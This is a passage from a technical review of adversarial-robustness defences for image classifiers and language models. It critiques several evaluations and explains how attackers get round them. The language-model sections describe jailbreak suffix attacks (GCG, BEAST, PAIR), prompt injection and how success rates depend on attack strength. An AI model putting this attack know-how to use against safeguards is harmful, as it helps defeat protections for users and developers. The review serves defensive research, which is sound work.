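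The experiment supports a narrower claim, that feedback and dropout together help against image changes that the attacker has not tailored to the network. The silencing happened during training, which points to regularisation rather than noisy gradients. If all the units are active at test time, ordinary PGD through the ten time steps would be a suitable next test, and EOT would be unnecessary. The preprint is also less clear-cut than the press release about feedback without dropout, which made the networks worse under random noise but better under the stronger FGSM attacks.

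### Turning noise into a guarantee

Randomised smoothing uses the averaged prediction as the classifier and proves something about it. Brau and colleagues describe the construction as a way to turn any base classifier into a new one that adds Gaussian noise to the input and returns the most common label. To classify and certify an image, the usual procedure is:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies and call the most common label A.
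2. Classify a large number of fresh noisy copies and count how many get the label A.
3. From this count, calculate a lower bound p_A on the true probability of A, with 99.9% confidence, for example. Also calculate an upper bound p_B on the probability of any other label.
4. If p_A is larger than p_B, return A together with the certified ℓ₂ radius. Otherwise, decline to answer.

The radius is

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

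Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

To see why this works, picture the noisy copies as a cloud around the image. A perturbation of length r moves the whole cloud by r, so less of it may lie in the region where the base classifier answers A. The loss is greatest when that region ends in a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. Even then, A's share is still at least

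Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ),

and by the same reasoning, the share of any other label is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 can lower A's share from 90% to 75% and raise another label's from 10% to 25%. At 0.64, both can reach 50%, and the guarantee ends.

The argument doesn't depend on the base classifier's layers or gradients, so an adaptive attack can't defeat the defence within the radius. It assumes that the attacker chooses the perturbation before the system draws its noise. An attacker who knew the draws in advance could look for a perturbation that works against those particular draws. However, the result of a vote over many draws barely changes from one set to the next, so submitting the same image repeatedly helps the attacker much less than it would against a single run of DiffPure.

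For a linear classifier, the certificate is exact. If an image has a score of 0.5 and the added noise has σ = 0.5, the score varies with a standard deviation of 0.277 and stays positive in 96.4% of draws, which gives a radius of 0.90. This is the distance from the image to the decision boundary, and any other σ gives the same answer. The noise makes the classifier's robustness measurable by counting votes, but doesn't increase it. The ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 still succeeds because its perturbation has an ℓ₂ length of 1.74.

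The certificate requires a lot of computation. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, give 1,000 noisy predictions as a typical number for smoothing. The number of votes also limits the certified radius. At 99.9% confidence and σ = 0.5, a unanimous vote of 100 copies certifies a radius of at most 0.75. The limit rises to 1.23 with 1,000 copies and 1.91 with 100,000.

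Random Self-Ensemble comes close to this procedure because it adds noise of 0.2 to the input and averages up to 50 runs. If it counted votes instead of summing probabilities, 50 unanimous runs would certify a radius of about 0.23, even with the extra noise in the later layers.

A larger σ allows a larger radius at the same p_A, but it also hides more of the image, and p_A falls when the base classifier can no longer recognise the image. An ordinary classifier does badly at σ = 0.5, where the noise has a standard deviation of half the range of a colour value. The two remedies are to train the base classifier on noisy images or to remove the noise before classification.

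### A denoiser before the classifier

Denoised smoothing puts a denoiser D in front of an ordinary classifier f and treats f(D(x)) as the base classifier. The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, so the certificate covers the denoiser and classifier together. A poor denoiser can shrink the certified radius, but the certificate remains valid.

With a diffusion model as the denoiser, the defender only has to find the step that matches σ. On the model's scale from −1 to 1, noise of 0.5 becomes noise of 1.0. The matching step is the one where

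(1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t = 1.0²,

or ᾱ_t = 0.5. With the schedule given for DiffPure, this is about step 260 of 1,000. The system multiplies the noisy image by √ᾱ_t and passes it to the diffusion model, which estimates the noise. Subtracting that estimate and rescaling gives the cleaned image in a single step.

DiffPure, like denoised smoothing, adds noise to the input, removes it with a denoiser and classifies the result. It does this once per prediction and gives no guarantee, and its measured accuracy has fallen as attacks have improved. Denoised smoothing repeats the process and takes a majority vote, which gives a certified accuracy that no attack within the stated radius can reduce.

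In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues combined a pretrained diffusion model with a pretrained classifier and certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ₂ radius of 0.5, without retraining either. LipNeXt certifies 41.2% at less than a third of that radius, but its certificate takes only one run and holds with certainty.

With one-step denoising, each vote needs one run of the diffusion model and one of the classifier, so 1,000 votes need 2,000 runs. Removing the noise one step at a time from step 260 would take about 261,000 runs for the same 1,000 votes. An ℓ₂ radius of 0.5 also guarantees little against an attacker who changes every pixel slightly. On ImageNet images at the usual 224 × 224 pixels, it covers ℓ∞ perturbations only up to about 0.33/255.

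### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a much cheaper use of noise and voting in 2024. Their defence, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, needs a single run of the network and no adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues describe its three parts:

1. The system makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds noise to each before and after scaling it back to full size, and gives the whole stack to the network. It also shifts the copies and changes their contrast and colours at random.
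2. Small linear classifiers read the activations of several intermediate layers, and each gives a score to every class.
3. A rule called CrossMax combines the scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers. The final score for a class is its third-highest value among the layers.

CrossMax is meant to stop one or two fooled layers from deciding the result. The original paper claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. As further evidence, it reported that an unlimited attack that started from a blank image and aimed for the class "cat" produced an image with cat-like features. Attacks on adversarially trained networks often produce such features, but attacks on networks with useless gradients would not be expected to.

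Zhang and colleagues nevertheless found severe masking with two causes. The first was the random noise and shifts, which made the loss jump between nearby images. Fixing the random draws made the loss much smoother, and averaging over many draws revealed its overall shape. The second cause was CrossMax, which depends on only a few of the layers' scores at a time.

Suppose five layers have normalised scores of 0, −0.4, −1.0, −1.1 and −3.0 for the correct class. CrossMax returns the median, −1.0. The gradient depends only on the third layer's score, so an attacker who follows it lowers that score. Once it falls below −1.1, CrossMax returns the fourth layer's score instead, and lowering the third layer's score further doesn't change the output. If the system returned the mean, the gradient would cover all five layers, and the attacker could look for a perturbation that lowers all five scores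 together.

Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced CrossMax with a mean while searching for adversarial examples, then tested the examples on the real defence. This resembles BPDA, except that the mean also replaced CrossMax in the forward pass. They added one technique at a time and measured accuracy on 100 images at ε = 8/255, using networks trained with the defence's published code.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
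|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD against the version with a mean | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Plain PGD with many steps already did better than AutoAttack, and replacing CrossMax caused the largest single drop on CIFAR-10. A second team's attack, based on APGD, reached 13.8% and 15.9%. Counting an image as broken if either attack succeeded lowered these figures to 10.9% and 13.6%. Most of the claimed robustness is gone, but some remains, whereas an undefended network keeps none.

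A simple check could have shown that the original evaluation was flawed. Zhang and colleagues retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack. The attack found one for only 60% of the images. The cat-like perturbations had been misleading because interpretable gradients, though common in robust networks, don't guarantee robustness.

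The first version of the re-evaluation was also wrong. Its attack ran in several stages, and each stage applied the perturbation limit relative to the previous stage's output instead of the original image. After ten stages, a perturbation could be ten times the allowed size. Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug and is credited in the corrected report. For the corrected PGD attack, Zhang and colleagues saved the adversarial images to disk and used a separate program to test them on the original defence.

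## Architecture combined with adversarial training

Ensemble Everything Everywhere was an attempt to get robustness without adversarial training. Structural changes have worked better when added to an adversarially trained network, but their contribution to the resulting robustness is easy to overestimate.

### Holding the training equal

Let R(A, T) be the robust accuracy of a network with architecture A after training procedure T. A paper that introduces a new layer along with a better training procedure may compare only R(new, new) with R(old, old). That difference is a sum of two parts:

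[R(new, new) − R(old, new)] + [R(old, new) − R(old, old)].

When a defence combines a new layer with a new adversarial training procedure, both can contribute to the improvement in robustness. Separating their contributions requires training the old architecture with the new procedure. Without that comparison, the layer may get credit for the whole improvement.

A controlled comparison measures the first bracket directly. The two networks differ in one component, have about the same number of parameters, and train on the same images for the same number of epochs, with the same attack and budget. The rule for choosing the final checkpoint must also be the same, because it can matter more than the component. For example, most of the lead of CIFS and the sparse Flying Bird networks came from late checkpoints.

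Using the same settings does not guarantee equally hard training, as seen with thermometer encoding, k-winners-take-all and Parametric Noise Injection. The final test therefore needs an attack that can handle the component, even if the training attack could not.

### Feature-denoising blocks

A perturbation too faint to see in an image can grow as it passes through a network. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) compared the activations for clean and attacked images and found that the attacked images produced strong activations in irrelevant parts of the image. They added four blocks to ResNet-152, a deep convolutional network, to smooth out this noise.

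Each block averages the features, mixes the channels with a 1 × 1 convolution, and adds the result to its own input. The best version uses non-local means, which replaces the features xᵢ at position i with

yᵢ = Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ / Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where j runs over all positions and f is largest for positions with well-matched features. This is a form of attention.

Averaging alone is a weak defence because an attacker can push neighbouring values in the same direction, as in the linear example. Xie and colleagues therefore trained the blocks and the rest of the network on adversarial examples, generated using PGD with 30 steps at ε = 16/256. Adversarial training of the ResNet-152 without the blocks took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs.

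The headline comparison was with adversarial logit pairing, an earlier training method that had kept 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under ten-step PGD. The new network kept 55.7%, a gain of 27.8 points. But ResNet-152 with the same training and no denoising blocks kept 52.5%, so the blocks account for 3.2 points of the gain. The other 24.6 came from the training and the different base network.

| Network, adversarially trained | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 2,000 steps | Five black-box attacks |
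|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% | 43.1% |
| With four denoising blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 42.6% | 46.4% |

The black-box tests used a larger budget of 32/256 and counted an image as correct only if all five attacks failed on it.

The blocks add parameters, so Xie and colleagues also tried a "null" block that keeps the 1 × 1 convolution but does no averaging. Several denoising versions have the same number of parameters as the null block, and all of these did better under white-box attack. Every denoising version also outperformed a network with four ordinary residual blocks added instead. Against the black-box attacks, however, the null block reached 44.1%, so the convolution accounted for about one point of the 3.3-point gain. Blocks that averaged only over nearby positions did at most 0.3 points better than the null block.

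Averaging without the convolution did not help either. Under ten-step PGD, that version had 52.1% accuracy, slightly less than the network with no blocks. The network apparently has to learn how much of the averaged signal to mix back in.

These controls make the three-point gain believable, and the attacker's gradients passed through the blocks without approximation. But all the white-box attacks were targeted, meaning each tried to produce one randomly chosen wrong class. An attacker who accepts any wrong class has an easier task, and the gain might be different against such an attacker.

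### Why the kink in ReLU matters

Some layers weaken adversarial training by degrading gradients, so a layer that improves gradients might strengthen it. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) argues that ordinary ReLU units are among the layers that weaken it.

The slope of ReLU is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. Suppose a unit's input is −0.01. An attacker who raised it by 0.05 would switch the unit on, but the gradient at −0.01 is zero, so the attack gets no hint of this. Parametric Softplus,

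(1/α) · log(1 + exp(αx)),

is a smooth approximation of ReLU. With α = 10, its slope at −0.01 is about 0.48, which tells the attack that the unit is about to matter. At −1 the slope is almost zero, as with ReLU.

Adversarial training uses gradients twice, once to find the perturbation and once to update the weights. Xie and colleagues separated the effects of these two uses by keeping ReLU on every forward pass and replacing its slope with that of Parametric Softplus only on chosen backward passes, much as BPDA does. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with single-step attacks at ε = 4/255 and tested it with 200-step PGD.

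| Change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ReLU throughout) | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Smooth slope when finding perturbations | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Smooth slope when updating weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Smooth slope for both | 68.9% | 36.9% |
| SiLU in place of ReLU throughout | 69.7% | 42.3% |

The better search for attacks raised robust accuracy by 1.5 points, and the better weight updates raised it by 2.8. Extra computation can also improve the search, since using two attack steps instead of one with ReLU raised robust accuracy by 0.6 points. Doubling the number of epochs did not replace the better weight updates, since it raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by 1.8.

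The last row of the table reports a change to the network itself. SiLU computes x · sigmoid(x), which is smooth and also responds to negative inputs, so its 9.3-point gain may not come entirely from removing ReLU's kink. Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation, since a smooth network gives the test attack better gradients too. A bigger concern is that the gain may be smaller with the multi-step attacks that most robust networks train on. The single-step attack used in training here depends on one gradient per image, so poor gradients probably harm it more.

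The paper also reports 58.6% robust accuracy for the much larger EfficientNet-L1, which is 11.6 points above the previous best. This network has a different architecture as well as smooth activations, so the result does not isolate the effect of smoothness.

### How sharply an activation should bend

Smoothness proved too simple a criterion. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied the activation function's second derivative, which measures how sharply the function bends. The second derivative is effectively infinite at ReLU's kink and at most 0.5 for SiLU.

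They used three families of functions, each with an adjustable sharpness α. One is Parametric Softplus, whose largest second derivative is α/4. Another is a generalised SiLU,

x / (1 + exp(−αx)),

with a largest second derivative of α/2. The third has a more complicated formula and reaches α. They adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with α set to every whole number from 1 to 50 and measured accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

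The results for the three families looked quite different when plotted against α, but the curves nearly coincided when plotted against the largest second derivative, up to a value of about 15. Robust accuracy rose until this derivative reached about 4, peaked between 4 and 10, and then fell. The same range was best with two other training methods, with WideResNet-28-10, and on CIFAR-100.

| Activation | Largest second derivative | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
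|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| ELU | 1.00 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| Mish | 0.64 | 82.63% | 48.75% |
| SiLU (also known as Swish) | 0.50 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| Generalised SiLU, α = 14 | 7.00 | 87.24% | 54.79% |

(The paper lists 0.362 for Mish, but the second derivative at zero works out at 0.64.)

SiLU was the best activation in the 2020 ImageNet experiments, but here it is more than three points worse than ReLU. ELU is also an exception to the pattern. It has the lowest robust accuracy even though its largest second derivative is greater than that of GELU, Mish or SiLU, so the size of that derivative can't be the whole explanation.

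Within these families, changing an activation's sharpness α doesn't change which functions a network can represent. If S is ordinary SiLU, for example, the version with sharpness α is S(αx)/α, so a network using S can reproduce it by multiplying the weights and biases before each activation by α and dividing the weights after it by α. Yu and colleagues' claim that a function which bends too little limits what the network can express therefore can't be literally true here. Sharpness does change where training starts and which weights count as large.

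This would explain why results for smooth activations vary so much between studies. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, limits how much a network can sharpen its activations. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that smooth activations worked well only when they exempted the scaling parameters of batch normalisation from this penalty. They kept ReLU in their final design.

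Yu and colleagues attribute the decline above 10 to a sharper loss landscape, in which small changes to the weights alter the loss more. They show that the second derivative appears in the formula for this sharpness. The sharpness they measured was lowest between 4 and 10, but they measured it on networks trained without adversarial examples.

The 3.4-point gain over ReLU is more convincing than the explanation for it. AutoAttack is a suitable test for a smooth deterministic network, and although each setting had only one training run, the agreement between the families makes a chance result unlikely. The comparison somewhat favours the new functions, because Yu and colleagues tuned the sharpness on this task but left the standard functions at their usual settings.

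### Blocks, depth and width

Huang and colleagues adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks to see which other design choices matter. The next table shows how robust accuracy changed as they rebuilt the basic block of a large residual network step by step. All versions had between 262 and 270 million parameters and needed about the same amount of computation. They trained each version on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and tested it with a 40-step version of Carlini and Wagner's attack at ε = 8/255.

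| Block | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 85.51% | 54.52% |
| Bottleneck, which narrows the channels before the main convolution | 85.47% | 55.07% |
| With the convolution split into parallel groups | 85.47% | 55.53% |
| With groups that also feed into one another | 86.29% | 56.94% |
| With residual squeeze-and-excitation | 86.55% | 57.78% |

The changes add a total of 3.3 points on CIFAR-10, with no single step adding more than 1.4, and 2.7 points on CIFAR-100. Most of the differences on CIFAR-10 are larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was at most about 0.3 points.

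Squeeze-and-excitation rescales each channel by a factor that the network computes from the whole image. It usually helps ordinary networks, but in its standard form it lowered robust accuracy. Huang and colleagues suspect that it suppresses or amplifies some channels too strongly. An attacker can influence the factors by changing the image, and the channel weights in CAS failed in the same way. With an added connection that bypasses the rescaling, squeeze-and-excitation improved robust accuracy.

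Depth and width are harder to compare fairly, because adding layers or channels also adds computation. Earlier studies disagreed about which helps more. At a fixed amount of computation, Huang and colleagues found that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones, and that the best ratio of depth to width was about 7 to 3. Rescaling the standard WideResNets this way added about two points and halved the number of parameters.

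In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran a similar study under fixed parameter budgets and drew up 18 design guidelines. They used these to build a family of networks that took first place on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard at the time. As with EfficientNet-L1, the ranking reflects the whole system and does not show how much each guideline adds.

Both studies tested design choices by experiment and offer little theory about why one block is more robust than another. Their recommendations may therefore not hold under different training methods, as happened with SiLU.

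### CARSO

CARSO makes a much larger structural change. Ballarin and colleagues (2025), in *Blending Adversarial Training and Representation-Conditional Purification via Aggregation Improves Adversarial Robustness*, attached a purifier to an adversarially trained classifier, but the purifier never sees the image directly. It works from the classifier's own activations:

1. The classifier processes the input, and the system records the activations of many of its layers.
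2. A decoder receives a compressed version of these activations together with a random code, and generates an image.
3. The system repeats step 2 with new codes until it has eight images.
4. The same classifier scores all eight, and the system combines the scores into one prediction.

The decoder comes from a variational autoencoder, a generative model that turns random codes into images. During the decoder's training, the frozen classifier received a mixture of clean and attacked images, and the decoder learned to produce the clean originals. Ballarin and colleagues reason that a perturbation grows as it passes through the classifier, so the activations reveal more about it than the pixels do.

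This type of decoder was chosen over a diffusion model because an attacker can compute exact gradients through it without BPDA. The main test was the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, with 100 steps and 20 draws per step at ε = 8/255.

| Dataset | Clean, classifier alone | Clean, CARSO | Attacked, classifier alone | Attacked, CARSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.16% | 86.86% | 67.73% | 76.13% |
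| CIFAR-100 | 73.85% | 68.06% | 39.18% | 66.65% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 65.19% | 56.32% | 31.30% | 53.56% |

CARSO's 76.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is higher than the 73.71% of the best network on RobustBench. Under a separate attack, PGD with EOT, its accuracy was 76.89%. No outside team appears to have published an attack on CARSO.

There are good reasons to expect a stronger attack on CARSO to succeed. On CIFAR-100, the attack lowered CARSO's accuracy by only 1.4 points, but lowered the accuracy of the classifier alone by almost 35. When Ballarin and colleagues built CARSO with classifiers that had no adversarial training, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 73.14% to 70.70%, although earlier autoencoder purifiers mostly failed against attacks on the whole system.

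The rule for combining scores is the likeliest source of masking. If lᵢᵅ is the classifier's score for class i on generated image α, CARSO gives class i a probability proportional to

exp(Σ_α exp(lᵢᵅ)).

The idea is that an attacker who lowers the correct class's score on one image can't cancel out the other seven. Ballarin and colleagues also tried simpler rules while keeping everything else the same.

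| Rule, on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Double exponential | 86.86% | 76.13% |
| Average of the scores | 86.88% | 0.86% |
| Average of the probabilities | 86.88% | 0.92% |
| Majority vote | 86.91% | 86.02% |

The researchers dismiss the majority-vote figure as gradient masking, because more than 99% of the gradients were zero or invalid. They take the collapse of the two averages as evidence for the double exponential.

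The opposite reading is more plausible. If an adversarial example gives the same wrong class a higher score than the correct one on all eight images, the wrong class also has the larger sum of exponentials, so the double exponential returns it, as averaging does. The 76.13% can be real only if most of the adversarial examples that averaging misclassifies leave the correct class well ahead on at least one of the eight images. The rules give almost identical accuracy on clean images, which suggests that the eight images rarely disagree that much.

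The double exponential can also reduce gradients to zero through rounding. If the correct class scores 5 and its nearest rival 2 on all eight images, the two sums are about 1,187 and 59. The rival's probability is then about exp(−1,128), which rounds to zero in single precision. The usual loss therefore has a gradient of zero, even though the formula is differentiable. This may not have happened in every case, since smaller scores would give a nonzero gradient and AutoAttack's built-in diagnostics raised no warning.

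To check for gradient masking, Ballarin and colleagues raised the perturbation budget to 0.95 and confirmed that accuracy fell below chance, to less than 4.7% on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues expect accuracy to reach zero at a budget of 0.5. One of the defences they broke had kept nearly 40% accuracy at that budget, and the paper proposing it had cited the fall in accuracy as the budget grew as evidence of robustness.

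Testing CARSO directly would take few resources. An attacker could find adversarial examples against the version that averages scores and try them on the real system, as Zhang and colleagues did with CrossMax. Until someone runs that test, CARSO's figures are weak evidence that purifying from activations adds any robustness.

### The size of the gains

A good structural change typically adds about three points of robust accuracy when training is held equal. Denoising blocks, a tuned activation function and a redesigned block each added between 3.2 and 3.4 points in their main tests. SiLU is the exception, adding 9.3 points on ImageNet, but it scored 3.3 points lower than ReLU on CIFAR-10.

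The gains look smaller among the strongest networks. In leaderboard figures that Ballarin and colleagues collected, a WideResNet-70-16 redesigned for robustness kept 71.07% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, while the standard version kept 70.69%. The smaller of the adversarially trained vision transformers led the standard version by a similar margin. The advantage of a different architecture was 0.4 to 0.6 points in these comparisons, though they match the training less strictly.

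## Architectural defences in language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. An attacker can swap or add tokens, but can't change a token by 3% as they could a pixel value, because each new token has a different vector. A defence therefore has no small ball of near-identical inputs to cover, and researchers have no agreed way to measure the distance between two texts. Instead, they usually limit where the attacker may write, and how much. Even with a limit of 20 tokens, a vocabulary of 128,000 allows about 10¹⁰² different sequences.

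The attacker's goal changes too. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in text the model should only process, such as an email, hoping the model will obey it. Papers report the attack success rate, and a lower rate is better for the defender.

The measured success rate of a jailbreak attack can depend more on how success is judged than on the defence. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) used three automatic judges to score the same set of jailbreak prompts. On undefended models, the average success rate was 23.2%, 44.8% or 96.0%, depending on the judge. With the defence, the corresponding rates were 16.0%, 41.4% and 96.9%.

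### A sparse autoencoder in the residual stream

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector for every token, and these running vectors make up the residual stream. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites such a vector as a sum of a few learned features and rebuilds the vector from them. For an activation h, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The code z typically has 16 times as many values as h, but training penalises large codes, so most of the values are zero for any given token. Researchers normally train SAEs to find out what a model represents internally. Saiyed and colleagues inserted a ready-made SAE at an intermediate layer of each of six open models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. The later layers receive ĥ instead of h, and the model's own weights do not change.

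The design resembles the fortified layers of Lamb and colleagues, but without the adversarial training. The later layers never receive the difference h − ĥ, which is the part of h that the few active features can't express. This could weaken an attack if the attack depends on some of that difference.

Saiyed and colleagues tested the defence with two attacks that append 20 or so tokens to a harmful request. GCG uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap, while BEAST builds the suffix by searching over likely continuations, without gradients. When each attack targeted the model under test, GCG's median success rate across the six models was 55.0% without the SAE and 19.05% with it. BEAST's median dropped by half, from 19.35% to 9.7%. (The paper's results for individual models give slightly different GCG medians, 53.2% and 20.0%.)

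Suffixes made for an undefended model also transferred less well to the defended one as the code became sparser. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, they succeeded on 21.2% of requests when about 310 features were active per token, 14.4% with 68 features and 0.9% with 11. The SAE's position also mattered, with transferred suffixes succeeding on 0.9% of requests when it was at layer 5 and 51.4% when it was at layer 35, compared with 77.3% on the undefended model.

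It is unknown how much the SAE reduces ordinary performance. Saiyed and colleagues say that intermediate layers give the best balance between robustness and clean behaviour, but they judge clean behaviour by how often the model answers harmful requests that have no suffix. They report no test of knowledge, reasoning or instruction-following. This gap is serious for the sparsest SAEs, because a model that has to describe every token with 11 features out of 16,000 may fail to answer a harmful request only because it can no longer answer most requests. Even on their own measure, the SAE made the smaller Llama model worse, raising the share of plain harmful requests it answered from 18.8% to 26.1%.

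### How hard the attack tried

Saiyed and colleagues call their attacks adaptive because GCG's gradients pass through the SAE. This tests the defence better than reusing old suffixes, but the detailed GCG results suggest that the attack performed poorly. The last three columns of the table all give success rates on the defended model.

| Model | Undefended, tuned suffix | Defended, no suffix | Defended, suffix tuned on undefended model | Defended, suffix tuned on defended model |
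|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 53.2% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 9B | 77.3% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma 27B | 74.8% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| Llama 8B | 49.5% | 26.1% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| Llama 70B | 43.1% | 10.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2% | 16.1% | 9.6% | 16.1% |

On both Llama models, a suffix tuned against the defence succeeded less often than no suffix, and on Mistral it made no difference. An attacker with full access can always send the plain request, so a working attack should succeed at least as often as that. On the Llama models, suffixes made without access to the defence also succeeded more often than those tuned against it, which is a classic warning sign of gradient masking. The oddest result is on Llama 70B, where suffixes tuned on the defended model succeeded on 42.7% of requests to the undefended model but only 5.5% of requests to the defended one.

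Taking the best of the three options for each defended model raises the median attack success rate from 20.0% to 25.0%. Choosing the best option for each request would raise it further. On the Gemma models, the tuned attack did beat the alternatives, and the SAE still cut its success rate by 45% to 55%.

The BEAST results are weaker evidence. On four of the six undefended models, BEAST's suffixes succeeded less often than the plain request did, so halving their success rate is little evidence of robustness.

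GCG ran for 500 steps with a 20-token suffix, which Nasr and colleagues give as its usual settings. They argue that a generic attack with a small budget is not adaptive, even when the attacker runs it on the defended model. Saiyed and colleagues also tried 1,500 steps on 50 requests, and concluded that longer optimisation alone would not easily get past the defence. But they tested these suffixes only on the version of the model they were not tuned on, so they left out the most important case, in which a suffix is tuned for longer on the defended model and then used against it. One of their results suggests that 500 steps were too few. Suffixes tuned on the defended Llama 8B succeeded on 24% of requests to the undefended version after 500 steps, and on 64% after 1,500.

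The attack also used the standard objective, which was not adapted to the SAE. Saiyed and colleagues rule out gradient masking because gradients flow through the SAE unblocked. But k-winners-take-all also had exact gradients, and the SAEs in their Llama sparsity test use the same operation, keeping only the k largest features. Their measurements on Llama 8B show that the attack gets stuck, with an average loss 31% higher with the SAE and successive gradients much more alike. They take this to mean that the SAE leaves the attacker fewer useful directions. Gradient masking could produce the same pattern, and only a stronger attack would distinguish the two explanations. Until someone runs one, 19.05% should be read as the success rate of a standard attack at its default settings.

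### Steering with sparse features

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) presents CC-Delta, a method that uses SAEs to defend against jailbreaks. The method pairs each harmful request with the same request inside a jailbreak template. It measures how the template changes each SAE feature on the words both prompts share, and selects the features that shift consistently. At run time, it pushes those features back towards their values for the plain request, which the model would normally refuse.

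Let Δ be the average shift, m a mask that selects the chosen features, and α the strength. The method changes the code to

z′ = z + α(m ⊙ Δ),

decodes it, and then adds back the reconstruction error h − ĥ. Because the decoder is linear apart from a constant, almost everything cancels, and the new activation is

h + αW_dec(m ⊙ Δ).

The last term is the same for every token and prompt. Assogba and colleagues point out that one can therefore compute it in advance and drop the SAE. The deployed defence then amounts to an extra bias term, which is barely an architectural change. This term also restores the part of the activation that Saiyed and colleagues' method relies on removing, so one method's success is not evidence that the other works, even though the papers have similar titles.

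Assogba and colleagues measured ordinary performance as well as safety on four models, and found that CC-Delta gave more safety for a given loss of performance than steering without an SAE. Performance fell mainly in instruction-following, which declined roughly in line with the gain in safety, while general knowledge barely changed. A form of adversarial training that perturbs a model's internal activations reached higher peak safety than CC-Delta on three of the four models.

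The tests covered thirteen attacks, twelve of them fixed ways of rewording or wrapping a request. The thirteenth, PAIR, uses a second language model to revise the request for up to twenty turns, based on the target's answers. PAIR is adaptive only in a limited sense, since it does not use the defended model's weights or the steering vector. The steering vector is a constant, so adding it leaves gradients intact. The gradient-based attack GCG would therefore be an easy next test, and gradient masking would not complicate the result.

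### Rotating the data

Designers can use the source of a text to defend against prompt injection, but not against jailbreaks. The software around the model can often distinguish the user's text from text that came from an untrusted source, such as an email or a web page. An ordinary model receives this information only indirectly, through position, wording or special marker tokens, and a word has the same embedding regardless of its source.

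Instructional segment embedding (ISE), which Tong Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a learned vector to each token's embedding according to its role. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees and leave those of instruction tokens alone. The rotation takes the values in pairs:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …).

For example, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), which has the same length and is perpendicular to the original. The rotation adds no parameters. An attacker who writes an email can't prevent it, because the software applies the label. An existing model needs only a change to its first step and some fine-tuning to learn what the rotation means. Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models on about 52,000 harmless tasks, without any adversarial examples. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same data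 with ISE, and with a standard architecture that marked the two parts with special tokens and an explanatory prompt.

The separation test puts an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the input. A model scores highly if it follows the instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. ASIDE raised this score over the standard architecture by 12.3 points (Llama 2 7B) to 44.1 points (Mistral 7B), while ISE did not consistently improve it. On a general test of answer quality, ASIDE scored within three points of the standard models.

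The next table gives average success rates over the six models on two benchmarks of injections hidden in data.

| Benchmark | Standard | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, injection after the data | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, injection before and after the data | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

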